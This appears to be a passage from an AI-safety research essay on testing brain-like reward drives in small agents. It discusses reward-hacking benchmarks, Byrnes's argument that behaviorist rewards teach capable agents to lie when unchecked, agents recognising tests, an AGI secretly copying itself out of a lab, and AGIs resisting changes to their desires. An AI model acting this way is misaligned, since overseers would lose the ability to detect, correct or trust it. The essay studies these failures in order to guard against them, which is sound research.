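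*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests for each feature of a program, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. It measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program length. This measure also counts honest mistakes, since a weak programmer may write features that work separately but fail together. Stronger models' smaller gaps are therefore probably due in part to better programming.

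These results may differ from Pan and colleagues' because the exploits in the two studies were not equally hard to find. All of Yao and colleagues' models could refuse a question, so extra capacity could do little to improve that exploit and may have helped with the real task instead. A test of a drive should therefore include exploits that small agents find difficult, such as carving a statue to feed, as well as ones any agent can manage, such as feeding a statue that is already there.

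Small runs can sometimes predict what larger ones will do. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained language models on coding tasks with known loopholes and fitted a simple simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For each task, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and how each batch of attempts changes them. The simulator then predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking in at least half of its attempts. Across eight new training set-ups, its typical error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up.

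The model's hacking rate before training was not enough for a prediction, because a model that rarely hacked at first could still learn the exploit quickly. The method also needs a detector for the loophole and samples of the larger model's behaviour before training. It can't predict an exploit that only the larger model would discover and that no detector recognises.

### A different learning algorithm

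Switching to a new learning algorithm mainly undermines fine-tuned weights and comparisons between drives. Booth and colleagues showed this for rewards in their world of food and water. Yao and colleagues found that an algorithm's weaknesses can also depend on the size of the model. Their stress test gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. The table shows how often three algorithms for training language models led to reward hacking.

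| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at every size tested | 48–53% at every size tested |
| RLOO | 67–68% at every size tested | 67–68% at every size tested |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

DAPO looks as vulnerable as RLOO at the smaller size but has the lowest rate of the three at the larger size. An experimenter who varied only the algorithm or only the size would have missed this.

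The learning algorithm can even affect whether an agent resists being switched off. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe a grid where the agent must cross a square that stops it half the time, unless it first presses a button that disables the interruption. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions that override the agent's actions, because it learns the value of the best actions whatever the agent actually did. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, interruptions included, so it may learn to avoid them. If a drive seems to make an agent willing to be interrupted, the actual cause may be Q-learning.

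### Planning with a broad world model

*RENEW* (2026) explains that a planning agent can practise on imagined experience. A result may therefore not hold for planning agents if it depended on an agent never happening to try an exploit. The car on the ramp had to try stopping before it could learn that stopping brought reward, but a planner could work this out without trying it.

Planning also makes goal misgeneralization more dangerous, because the reward function can correct a bad plan only after the agent has carried it out. Byrnes points out that this is too late if the plan is to copy the agent to another computer or edit its reward function. A small experiment can't measure this risk if every mistake is reversible, as in a gridworld where the episode restarts and the correction improves the next attempt.

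A planner can fail even with a perfect reward function, because its world model may be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that would do better in the real world. For example, a model that wrongly predicts wax fruit will nourish a companion might rank collecting wax fruit above looking for real food. The paper proves that such errors are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. It also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid a less strict form of exploitation. A MiniGrid agent may learn an almost perfect model of its room, so a good result there provides little evidence about planning with a broad but patchy model of the real world.

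### "Don't lie" and "don't get caught lying"

Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that as agents trained with behaviorist rewards become more capable, they will be more likely to come to like breaking rules when they can get away with it. A behaviorist reward can punish only detected lies, and no detector is perfect, so some lies will go unpunished and help the agent get what it wants. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has led to reward, including these undetected lies.

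Byrnes expects this liking to start with trivial cases and generalise. An AGI in a laboratory might eventually want to copy itself secretly onto the internet, because a copy outside the laboratory could help with almost anything it is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for good scientific papers, for example, the copy could run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters.

Leike and colleagues built a small version of the underlying problem, in which a yellow square is a shortcut to the goal. The agent loses points for stepping on it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The designer wants the agent to behave the same way in both cases, but the agent scores higher if it takes the shortcut when the supervisor is absent.

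A weak agent may pass such a test because it can't tell when it would be caught. In the game with two boxes, a lie earned 1 − 2*q* points on average if the partner checked with probability *q*. If the partner checks on 60 per cent of turns and the agent can't predict which, each lie loses 0.2 points on average, so the agent does best by always telling the truth. An agent with the same drive that could predict every check would lie on the other 40 per cent of turns and gain a point each time. The weak agent's honesty is therefore little evidence of how a stronger agent with that drive would learn to behave.

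### Objections and Byrnes's replies

Byrnes thinks developers should, as a check, stage tempting opportunities to misbehave and punish the agent whenever it takes one, but he doubts that this would change what the agent wants. He thinks the agent would learn only which opportunities were traps. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several failed escapes still wants to escape, and will leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gate.

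Another hope is that the agent will learn "follow the rules" rather than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", because learning favours simple rules. Byrnes replies that MuZero can learn rules with exceptions, such as that ghosts in Pac-Man are bad to touch except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity could decide between the two rules only if the agent's experience favoured neither, but the agent will have benefited from secretly breaking rules.

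Rohin, a commenter on the post, argued that each reward covers only a limited period of action, so power-seeking that succeeds after that period would earn nothing in training. On this view, Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that it is inevitable. Byrnes answered that people make plans that span far longer than anything they have been rewarded for, such as his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. This shows that a brain-like system can have long-term aims, but an AGI's aims would still depend on how its value function generalises.

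Rohin also objected that AI systems supervising the agent need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes accepted that this undermined part of his argument and rewrote it. He still thinks supervision is more likely to prevent bad behaviour than to prevent the agent from wanting it. He compares the agent to a child who wants to go to space because they enjoy climbing. It is easy to keep the child out of a rocket but hard to ensure that they never get a thrill from climbing.

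A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a more general difficulty with predicting motives from rewards. Training selects for behaviour, and an agent might behave well because it wants reward, because it has picked up many separate habits, or because it has some distant goal. An agent that valued honesty could earn as much reward as a schemer if lying never increased reward in training, but it earns less if undetected lies do. In the game with two boxes, the honest agent earns 0 points a turn, while a perfect predictor earns 0.4. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often undetected misbehaviour is rewarded in training, which small experiments can measure.

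The argument may also apply to non-behaviorist rewards, since an agent could learn to fool those too. One commenter suggested that the agent might fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the reward function detects. Byrnes partly agreed, and said that his argument applies to curiosity, which is a non-behaviorist drive. He puts his hope in human moral drives. In an example from *Reward Function Design*, an all-powerful being offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he will secretly destroy a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know.

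Byrnes has shown that a behaviorist reward gives capable agents a reason to deceive, but not that every such agent will learn to act on it. In *Self-dialogue*, a longer version from February 2025, he wrote that this question had long confused him. Until someone answers it, an experimenter shouldn't treat an agent's honesty when deception is reliably detected as evidence that it would be honest when detection is unreliable.

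### Knowing that it is a test

If an agent could recognise its tests, every behavioural result would be in doubt, which is one reason Cannell wants to keep his agents ignorant. Language models provide partial evidence on how likely this is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use in six models, with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. This is stronger evidence than the probe scores because it comes from what the model wrote.

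It isn't clear how this awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it follows a power law across four model families. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) studied 11 models and found that the trend within a family could reverse direction or run the opposite way, so no single simple law fits them all. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters react mostly to a test's format, though the larger ones among them begin to use context. Changing the format might therefore be enough to hide a test from a small model but not from a large one.

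Language models also sometimes exceed the limits their developers intended. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. Its scores for deception and sabotaging oversight also rose, while a comparison model's fell. Deng and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face to show why developers can't assume they will find every loophole in advance.

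Language models are an imperfect guide to agents trained on innate drives. Byrnes explains in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a language model first learns to predict human text, which directly teaches it to produce similar text. An agent that learns from scratch may predict what another agent will do without any tendency to copy it, and would imitate kindness only if its rewards had made it want to. Language models can therefore make such agents look safer than they are, because much of a language model's good behaviour comes from imitating people. They can also exaggerate the problem of test awareness, because their training data includes text about AI tests, unlike a gridworld agent's.

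A gridworld agent could still learn to recognise a test from something simple, such as a statue that appears only in test rooms. To check, the experimenter could train a classifier to tell test rooms from training rooms using only the agent's observations. If the classifier succeeds, the agent might be able to do the same, and the experimenter should put the telltale objects in the training rooms too.

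### Testing several sizes

To see how a drive behaves as agents improve, an experimenter can train agents with the same drive at four sizes, each with ten times as many parameters as the last. The design should include at least two learning algorithms, each with and without planning. With 20 agents per combination, this takes 320 runs, or about 12 days on one graphics processor at Craftax-Coop's published 52 minutes a run. Larger networks and planning would take longer. Twenty agents is still a small sample, and a failure that affects one agent in 20 would not appear in it about 36 per cent of the time.

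Larger networks can need more training, and some never become more capable, so the experimenter should train each agent until its reward levels off and measure its ability on a separate task. The experimenter should also report each agent's drive reward, its score on the designer's objective, and the gap D − O from the previous section.

An agent can fail the true objective completely and still earn as much reward as one that does the task. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compared two handwritten policies on 20 layouts. One carried dirt to a bin and earned 23.9 points of reward and 3.6 points on the true objective. The other hid the dirt by standing on it and earned 24.0 and 0. If larger agents switched from cleaning to hiding dirt, their reward would barely change.

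A trend is evidence only within the range of agent sizes, environments and run lengths tested. Testing four sizes of agent in one gridworld provides no evidence about how concepts shift between a sandbox and reality, or whether values change after the experiment ends.

### Three honest sizes and a fourth

Suppose that the partner in the game with two boxes checks on 60 per cent of turns and gives slight clues beforehand. An agent recognises checked and unchecked turns with the same accuracy, *a*. If it lies whenever it expects no check, it gains a point for each undetected lie and loses one for each detected lie:

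average points per turn = 0.4*a* − 0.6(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.6

Lying is therefore the more rewarding strategy only when the accuracy is above 60 per cent. The table gives invented accuracies for four sizes and assumes that every agent learns the most rewarding strategy. D is the points per turn divided by the 0.4 that a perfect predictor would earn, and O is the share of truthful signals.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Truthful signals | Points per turn | D − O |
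|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51% | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| 100,000 | 54% | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| 1 million | 58% | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| 10 million | 70% | 54% | 0.10 | −0.29 |

At the first three sizes, all of the agents' signals are truthful, so an experimenter who extrapolated from them would expect the fourth size to be honest too. Instead, it lies on nearly half of its turns. The gap of −1 was a warning, because it meant that a dishonest strategy could earn reward that none of the agents had yet found. The accuracy column was a better warning, because accuracy was rising towards a threshold that the experimenter could calculate from the reward function. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues reported may have had similar causes, but predicting such changes requires knowing which ability to measure.

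The experimenter might respond by raising the penalty for a detected lie from 2 points to 5. Lying would then be worthwhile only for an agent that predicted checks with more than about 86 per cent accuracy, so agents of all four sizes would be honest again. But an agent with 90 per cent accuracy would still lie, and one that can predict every check can avoid any penalty, however large, by lying only when there is no check.

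### When a small failure should count

Leike and colleagues describe gridworlds as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. Anyone who wants to use a drive that failed in a gridworld should have to explain why a more capable agent would do better. Greater intelligence isn't enough of an explanation, because the larger, more capable traffic agents were the ones that stopped on the ramp.

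A good explanation would identify a weakness in the learner and predict what happens when the experimenter removes it. If Metoyer's agents failed because they couldn't plan, planning agents of the same size should press the reset less and solve DoorKey. But if the reward function itself gives more points for the wrong behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better learner to behave better.

Small runs can also help choose between designs before anyone pays for a large run. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to search for safer orders in which to present the same coding tasks. In real training with those orders, the models trained for 96.6 per cent longer before hacking became dominant. An experimenter could similarly use small agents to decide which candidate drives are worth an expensive test.

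## Changes in values over a lifetime that short runs miss

Metoyer's agents trained for about two million steps each. At one decision a second and 16 waking hours a day, an animal would make that many decisions in about 35 days. As an illustration, suppose that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of value drift, a lasting change in its learned values. The chance of seeing the change depends heavily on how long one watches:

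35-day run: 1 − 0.9999³⁵ ≈ 0.35 per cent

30-year life: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁹⁵⁷ ≈ 67 per cent

An experimenter who trained 20 agents for 35 days each would have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing even one such change.

The daily rate is invented, and real changes probably don't happen at a steady rate. Some may need a lot of practice, while others may follow a particular event, such as learning a new concept. An experimenter who knows the cause of a change may be able to create that cause instead of waiting 30 years.

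### Fitting the reward too well, or not well enough

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a brain-like AGI as running two learning algorithms at once. The first learns about the world without changing desires, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The second changes desires in response to reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. An AGI needs the first algorithm to get anything important done, but the second keeps pulling its desires closer to the reward function, including any flaws in it. Byrnes calls too much of this over-sculpting.

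Over-sculpting can take longer to appear than a test lasts. For example, an agent might learn to feed companions and value doing so at 0.8. Feeding a statue that falsely triggers the detector is worth 1, but the agent's estimate for it starts at 0, and the agent feeds a statue by accident only once every 200,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten accidents raise the estimate to 0.65, so the agent still prefers companions when a two-million-step run ends. The sixteenth accident, after about 3.2 million steps, raises the estimate to 0.81, and the agent starts looking for statues.

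The designer could switch off the second algorithm after two million steps. The agent would still prefer companions, but it would also keep any mistakes it had already made, and these can depend on the order of its experiences. Take two agents with a learning rate of 0.4 that earn 1 point for feeding a companion and lose 1 point when it bites. The first agent feeds the companion ten times before it bites, so the agent's estimate of the value of feeding falls from about 1 to about 0.2, and it keeps feeding. The second agent is bitten on its first attempt, so its estimate falls from 0 to −0.4, and it stays away. With some exploration, the second agent might discover its mistake, but only if its desires can still change.

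Byrnes calls this opposite problem under-sculpting. He offers no neat solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison".

### Omega hates aliens

Byrnes thinks people partly avoid the dilemma, because some of their desires stop updating only in certain situations. His example leads up to the bubble tea offer described earlier. On the first day, the all-powerful being, Omega, offers him a button that will put a slightly annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye but protect 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. Omega returns every day with a worse deal, until on the tenth day Byrnes refuses to destroy a planet for the bubble tea.

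In Byrnes's account of scheming, an AGI with a behaviorist reward would become more willing to accept such offers each time it accepted one undetected. Byrnes thinks he doesn't change in this way because the thought of suffering aliens is itself unpleasant to him. His innate detectors for faces and voices probably wouldn't respond to the aliens even if he met them. But those detectors trained a learned model on real people, and that model also responds to the idea of a suffering alien.

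Like a fear of hidden spiders, this response would fade if the model learned from every thought. Byrnes proposes that the brain updates the model only when the innate detectors sense a person. A simple version in code would be

score ← score + α × present × (target − score)

where "present" is 1 if the detectors sense a person and 0 otherwise. If the score for a suffering alien is 0.8, it is still 0.8 after ten thoughts about the alien. Without the "present" term, and with α = 0.1 and a target of 0, it would fall to 0.28. An agent that had such thoughts only once a month would take most of a year to lose that much concern, so a 35-day run would show very little of the loss.

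Byrnes admits this account is oversimplified. The rule would also preserve errors, since an agent that had wrongly learned to ignore some kind of being would not correct the mistake by thinking about it.

### Old values and new concepts

An agent's behaviour can also change while its desires stay the same, because desires refer to concepts and those concepts can change. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives the example of people who treat bees as automatons until they read a blog post or their friends start caring about bees. People can also lose such concern. He adds that people's motives affect what they conclude. For example, someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant may shut that person out. An AGI with similar drives might come to neglect people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

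Freezing an AGI's desires doesn't prevent this. In 2023 Byrnes proposed finding the concept of "human flourishing" in an AGI's world model, making it a very strong desire, and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. He has since become more pessimistic about the plan. The AGI would keep learning about the world, and might one day have to decide whether a copied mind can flourish, a question its earlier experience hadn't settled. Byrnes considers this kind of problem especially serious for designs that limit updates to desires.

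### Agents that act on their own drives

An agent that understands its own learning can try to control it. People may avoid an addictive drug because they fear coming to want it, which Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". They can also interfere with a reward directly, as an alcoholic does by taking disulfiram. An AGI might have more direct methods, such as lowering its own learning rate, because changing code is much easier than brain surgery.

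Byrnes expects AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default. He imagines someone who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making progress on a long disarmament project. This person would refuse a drug or a meditation workshop that would make them content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. The same reasoning would lead an AGI to protect its current desires from change, whether they are good or bad.

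But he doesn't think this resistance is inevitable. People are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and say they have become wiser. Some teenagers, on the other hand, are horrified by the idea of becoming conservative later in life. An AGI might have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek some changes, so a designer can't safely assume either resistance or acceptance.

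An agent may also discover that two of its values conflict and decide how to resolve the conflict. A person who loves animals and eats meat might become a vegetarian, or might decide that animals matter less than they had thought. This kind of reflective revision can change behaviour suddenly after years without apparent change.

Byrnes worries in particular about one such conflict, between desires about how the world turns out and pride in being honest or helpful. In his scheme, sympathy mainly creates the former, while the wish for approval also creates the latter. He thinks an AGI needs both, but that the desires about outcomes may override the pride in the long run. One possible reason is that an agent with a long-term project has a motive to get rid of any scruple that keeps obstructing it.

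He also argues both sides of whether pride can last without real approval. His pessimist says that people's behavior deteriorates when they have unchecked power or no social contact. His optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, but if the pessimist is right, an agent's honesty might start to fail only after a long period of isolation.

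### Networks that stop learning

Continual-learning experiments are long enough to reveal some slow changes, although they measure skill rather than values. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). On a floor with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, but a test of 2 million steps would have ended while it was still improving.

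When the friction changed every two million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Most units in its network had gone dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active. Dohare and colleagues call this decline in the ability to learn "loss of plasticity". *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes loss of plasticity, which prevents a network from acquiring new knowledge, from forgetting, which erases old knowledge. Dohare and colleagues' remedy resets a tiny share of the least-used units at each step. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt.

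McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, ran a similar experiment for 400 million steps, with 15 runs per method. Agents with an ordinary optimiser reached a high peak and later collapsed, and the number of dormant units grew faster after roughly 200 to 300 million steps. Completely resetting little-used units also led to collapses. The researchers' own method, which moves each unit only part of the way back to a random starting point, was the only one with no collapses. They counted a collapse when the score stayed at least 8,000 below an earlier peak for at least four million steps. With a threshold of 10,000, two of the older reset methods also had no collapses, though a method that never scores very high can't fall that far.

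At one decision a second, 400 million steps would take about 19 years. But the agents trained in 2,048 parallel worlds. If the total counts all of them, each world covered only about three and a half days, so the network learned from many ants that each lived no longer than that.

Loss of plasticity could easily mislead someone testing a drive. An agent might keep the same values for 50 million steps only because it can no longer learn new ones. The remedy, resetting units that seem useless, might erase values. McCutcheon and colleagues judge a unit by how strongly recent training would change it, so a unit that matters only when a friend is ill could look useless for long periods. If each reset moved its weights 1 per cent of the way to random values, the original weights' contribution would fall to 37 per cent after 100 resets. The ant experiments didn't test whether resets erase values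 in this way.

### Rewards that change over generations

The drives themselves can also change. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates a population of creatures called Ents that eat, collect objects and reproduce. At the start, an Ent earns 0.3 points per unit of food, 1 point per offspring and 0.3 points for each coin it picks up, although coins are useless. These amounts stay fixed during its life. When an Ent becomes a mother, it compares the reward it has received from each source with an inherited expectation for its age. It passes on a slightly higher reward for sources that gave more than expected and a slightly lower one for those that gave less. The punishment for pain never changes. All Ents share one policy, which can keep learning throughout.

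Bailey then supplied more and more coins, until the Ents spent so much time collecting them that they had too little left to feed themselves and reproduce. The table shows how many populations survived.

| Condition | Coins increase quickly | Coins increase slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Continued learning, fixed rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Continued learning, changing rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
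| The same, with evolving bodies | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

In the surviving populations, the reward for a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. With fixed rewards, the first population to collapse lasted 6,100 seconds of simulated time, about 30 times the Ents' initial maximum lifespan. All the fixed-reward populations were still alive at 6,000 seconds, so a test that ended then would have missed the collapses.

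When Bailey made coins provide energy and increase the chance of reproduction, the reward for a coin rose to its maximum of 1. The reward for food, which the designer had included as a basic drive, fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less as the population came to depend on coins. A sympathy drive would probably fade in the same way unless helping others also helped an Ent to reproduce.

A learning agent might also exploit this process by behaving in ways that raise its future rewards. Bailey found no systematic rise in rewards under constant conditions, but leaves open whether one would appear in a more complex world. The experiment studied drives that change from one generation to the next, so it doesn't show how one agent's drives would change during its life. Bailey suggests that agents without offspring could periodically replace themselves with updated versions, which would be closer to change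 within a single life.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a drive that persists across tasks and sets what a language model should keep pursuing and when it should stop. The preprint argues that alignment would then have to hold for the whole continuing system, and would require a boundary around the system to control what it observes, remembers and has authority to do. Shkolnikov tested neither the combined system nor the boundary.

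The experiment used a much simpler controller with 20 adjustable numbers, which steered a body around a virtual Petri dish. No controller received a reward. Each had a limited lifetime that ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when it ended, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. In one world, the controllers evolved a solution Shkolnikov had not intended, a constant backward push that kept the body near food without using the sensors. In another, Shkolnikov reversed the signal for the food's direction halfway through. Populations that could no longer mutate then spent less than 1 per cent of their time near food, while those that could still adapt recovered in all three runs and exceeded the 40.5 per cent that the best constant push could achieve.

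Shkolnikov lists nine risks of persistent agents and counts only two as demonstrated, the unintended strategy and the change in behaviour during operation. Alignment erosion, in which an agent drops a safe behaviour because doing so helps it persist, is "implied" but untested. The controllers' learned way of finding food changed, but they still had to stay near food to survive. All the adaptation came from mutation and replacement, so no individual controller revised its own behaviour.

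### Three tests for a small sandbox

The most direct test is to measure an agent's values repeatedly during a long run. The experimenter can save a copy of the agent every million steps, turn off the copy's learning and give it the choice and devaluation tests described earlier. The original never takes the tests, so they can't change its values. A second copy should learn a new task with a fixed amount of training, to measure how well the agent can still learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a held-out task in this way, because comparing successive tasks in the main run works only if they are equally difficult.

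| Result | The copy learns the new task as well as before | The copy learns it less well |
|---|---|---|
| Values unchanged | The values have probably been stable so far | The agent may have lost the ability to change |
| Values changed | The agent's values have probably drifted | Damage to the network may explain the change |

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. With 50 measurements and a 5 per cent chance of error each time, an experimenter should expect two or three apparent changes in an agent whose values never change. Counting a change only when two measurements in a row show it reduces the expected number of false alarms to about 0.12, if the errors are independent. Some agents should also spend a long period without companions or approving villagers, to test whether concern and pride fade. A 30-year life contains about 631 million decisions, and one agent running at 1,000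 steps a second could complete it in about a week.

In the second test, the experimenter gives the agent control over its sympathy drive, the penalty for thinking that its companion is starving. One lever switches the drive off permanently, another prevents later changes to it, and a third does nothing. A door further on halves the drive's strength when the agent walks through it. The agent's world model learns from recordings of other agents what the levers and the door do. The table gives the results one might expect.

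| How the agent chooses plans | Lever that switches the drive off | Lever that protects the drive from the door |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Pulls it, because the penalties stop | Leaves it alone, because the door reduces penalties |
| By present values, and it cares about the companion | Leaves it alone, because the companion would starve | Pulls it before using the door |
| By present values, and it cares about its own comfort | Pulls it | Leaves it alone |

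The last two agents may have the same planning code and reward function, so the levers can help show which value an agent has learned. An agent that learns only by trial and error needs a different version, in which the experimenter restores the drive at the start of each episode. Otherwise the agent can switch the drive off only once and cannot learn from repeated attempts.

The third test is designed to change the agent's concept of a companion. The agent first lives among companions that move and eat, and learns to feed them. It then sees a puppeteer pulling the strings of half of them, and finds that food put in these puppets' mouths falls out of the back. Later, a grey stone turns out to be a sleeping companion. Before training, the experimenter has to decide which of these objects the agent should feed.

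This test needs a model-based agent, and Byrnes's two learning algorithms suggest dividing the agents into four groups. After the first stage, one group keeps updating its world model but not its desires, a second updates its desires but not its world model, a third updates both, and a fourth updates neither. If the first group stops feeding puppets, the new concept must be responsible, because the agents' desires have not changed.

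### Revisions that need a more capable agent

A small agent can easily have conflicting drives. A hungry forager with one piece of food may be driven both to eat it and to give it away, and with practice it will settle on some compromise. To revise its values by reflection, it would also have to recognise that they could be different, predict how it would behave after each possible change, and judge which change would be best.

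An experimenter can build some of this into a gridworld planner by giving it a variable for the strength of each drive and a model of what happens when that variable changes. But the planner also needs a standard for choosing between its drives, and if the experimenter writes that standard, it will largely determine the result. An agent programmed to keep its strongest drive will keep it, but this is very little evidence of what an AGI would choose.

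A small agent, such as a forager that knows only food, walls and companions, can't do other parts of reflection because it has no general concepts to reason with. The reader who starts to care about bees has to understand an argument, relate it to what they know about suffering, and apply the conclusion to insects they have never seen. They may then adopt a principle, such as avoiding needless harm to any animal, that isn't part of any of their innate drives.

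A language model can write at length about conflicts between honesty and a long project, but it may only be imitating people. Testing whether an agent with innate drives would give up its honesty for such a project requires an agent that can plan the project, notice that honesty is getting in the way, and work out how to change itself. An agent that capable might also be able to tamper with the sandbox.

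## Deciding what to build and publish when drive tests could speed up AGI

Testing whether an agent would revise its own values requires an agent that learns a broad model of the world, plans with it and understands its own learning. Nobody has such an agent, and anyone who built one for the test would learn a lot about building AGI. Simpler tests involve a milder form of the same trade-off. Metoyer's agents in DoorKey reveal almost nothing about how to build AGI, but they can't show whether a planner would also get stuck pressing the reset. An agent that plans, remembers absent friends and keeps learning for years would be much closer to brain-like AGI, so it would provide much better evidence about how such an AGI would behave.

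AI safety researchers call this capabilities spillover, meaning that safety research makes it easier for others to build more powerful AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, similarly argues that solving nearly all of the problems in copying a human brain into software would be great, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, because AI companies would take the parts that work. A drive test doesn't aim to copy anybody, but a half-finished brain-like agent might likewise be more useful to a company than to the person testing drives on it.

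### How a test can help other developers

The learning algorithm is the most obvious thing to leak. Suppose existing planners learn too slowly to recognise companions from images, so the experimenter invents one that needs a tenth as much practice. That planner would work just as well in an agent built to increase a bank balance.

A drive can also make agents more capable by itself. Burda and colleagues' agents never found the goal in their maze without a curiosity bonus, and the reward Metoyer found by search raised the score on KeyCorridor from almost zero to 0.457. Those drives were meant to improve performance, but a drive meant to produce kindness could do so by accident, for example by making agents watch their companions closely and so pick up their skills.

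Environments and code help anyone who downloads them, whether they want to build a stronger agent or a kinder one. For example, Craftax-Classic runs more than 250 times faster than the original Crafter, which is equally useful for both goals.

A paper with no code can still show that an approach works, and other groups may then put money into an idea they had dismissed. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, confidence in an approach spreads easily, as do methods and tools, partly because researchers change jobs.

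### Which drives give the most away

Byrnes's three categories of drive are a reasonable first guide. Category A drives, such as curiosity, are needed for intelligence, so a better one brings AGI closer almost by definition. But much has already been published on curiosity, and Byrnes suggests in *Two subsystems* that the rest of the category may be easy. A drive to attend to human language, for example, needs only a classifier that can tell speech from other sounds. He thinks a competent researcher might find a sufficient set of drives after a couple of tries, though it might also be very hard. Withholding another variation on a novelty bonus would therefore achieve little, but it might achieve more to withhold a drive that let agents learn long sequences of skills, which existing bonuses don't.

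Work on Category B drives for kindness or following norms probably speeds up AGI least, because an AGI can be capable without them. It could still speed up AGI indirectly by making products more usable. A household robot that notices when it is upsetting someone would sell better than one that doesn't, and the income could pay for more capable robots. Someone could also turn the code for sympathy into code for cruelty, perhaps by changing a single sign.

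A drive's category isn't enough to decide whether to build or publish it, because the method behind it may be more general. Byrnes's sympathy drive needs a way to connect reward to a concept the agent has learned, such as "my friend is upset". A company could use the same method to reward an agent for "the customer is about to buy". Category C drives vary even more in usefulness. Publishing the code for a bank-balance drive would help no one, because any programmer could write it, but a working drive to do what a supervisor wants would be very valuable to safety researchers and companies.

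### What aintelope and Byrnes chose

The volunteers at aintelope faced this decision in 2022. They kept their code private and, in their announcement, asked what other people thought of that choice. The benchmarks that some members later published revealed little about brain-like learning, because their agents were a standard DQN learner, language models and handwritten rules.

Byrnes would like researchers to work out the brain's drives before its learning algorithms, ideally long before, so that developers know how to build compassion by the time they can build an AGI. He thinks the field is doing the opposite, with almost all the neuroscientists who are good at algorithms studying the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He also wants the cortex to stay mysterious for as long as possible, to leave more time for safety research.

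This preference explains why he supports connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. He thinks a detailed map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, like a network's trained weights, and reveals little about how it learned. A map of the hypothalamus or brainstem, by contrast, shows the innate circuits. The more skeptical post on whole brain emulation argues that any research powerful enough to lead to a useful copy of a person will produce dangerous partial results first.

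When deciding whether to share an idea, Byrnes would consider exactly what one is saying, to whom and in what context. Somebody has probably already proposed whatever breakthrough will lead to AGI, and few people listened. An unknown person who repeats the idea online does little harm, even if it is right, but a famous researcher who presents it at a major conference might do a lot, as might anyone who releases ready-to-use code. Byrnes would also ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before AGI arrives. If they are, a safety researcher can often work on something else until they do.

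Byrnes is a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit that also funds a project to build brain-inspired AGI. This connection is relevant to his advice on what to publish, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong, and his preference for keeping the workings of the cortex unknown hardly favours such a project.

### Who is already paying for brain-like AI

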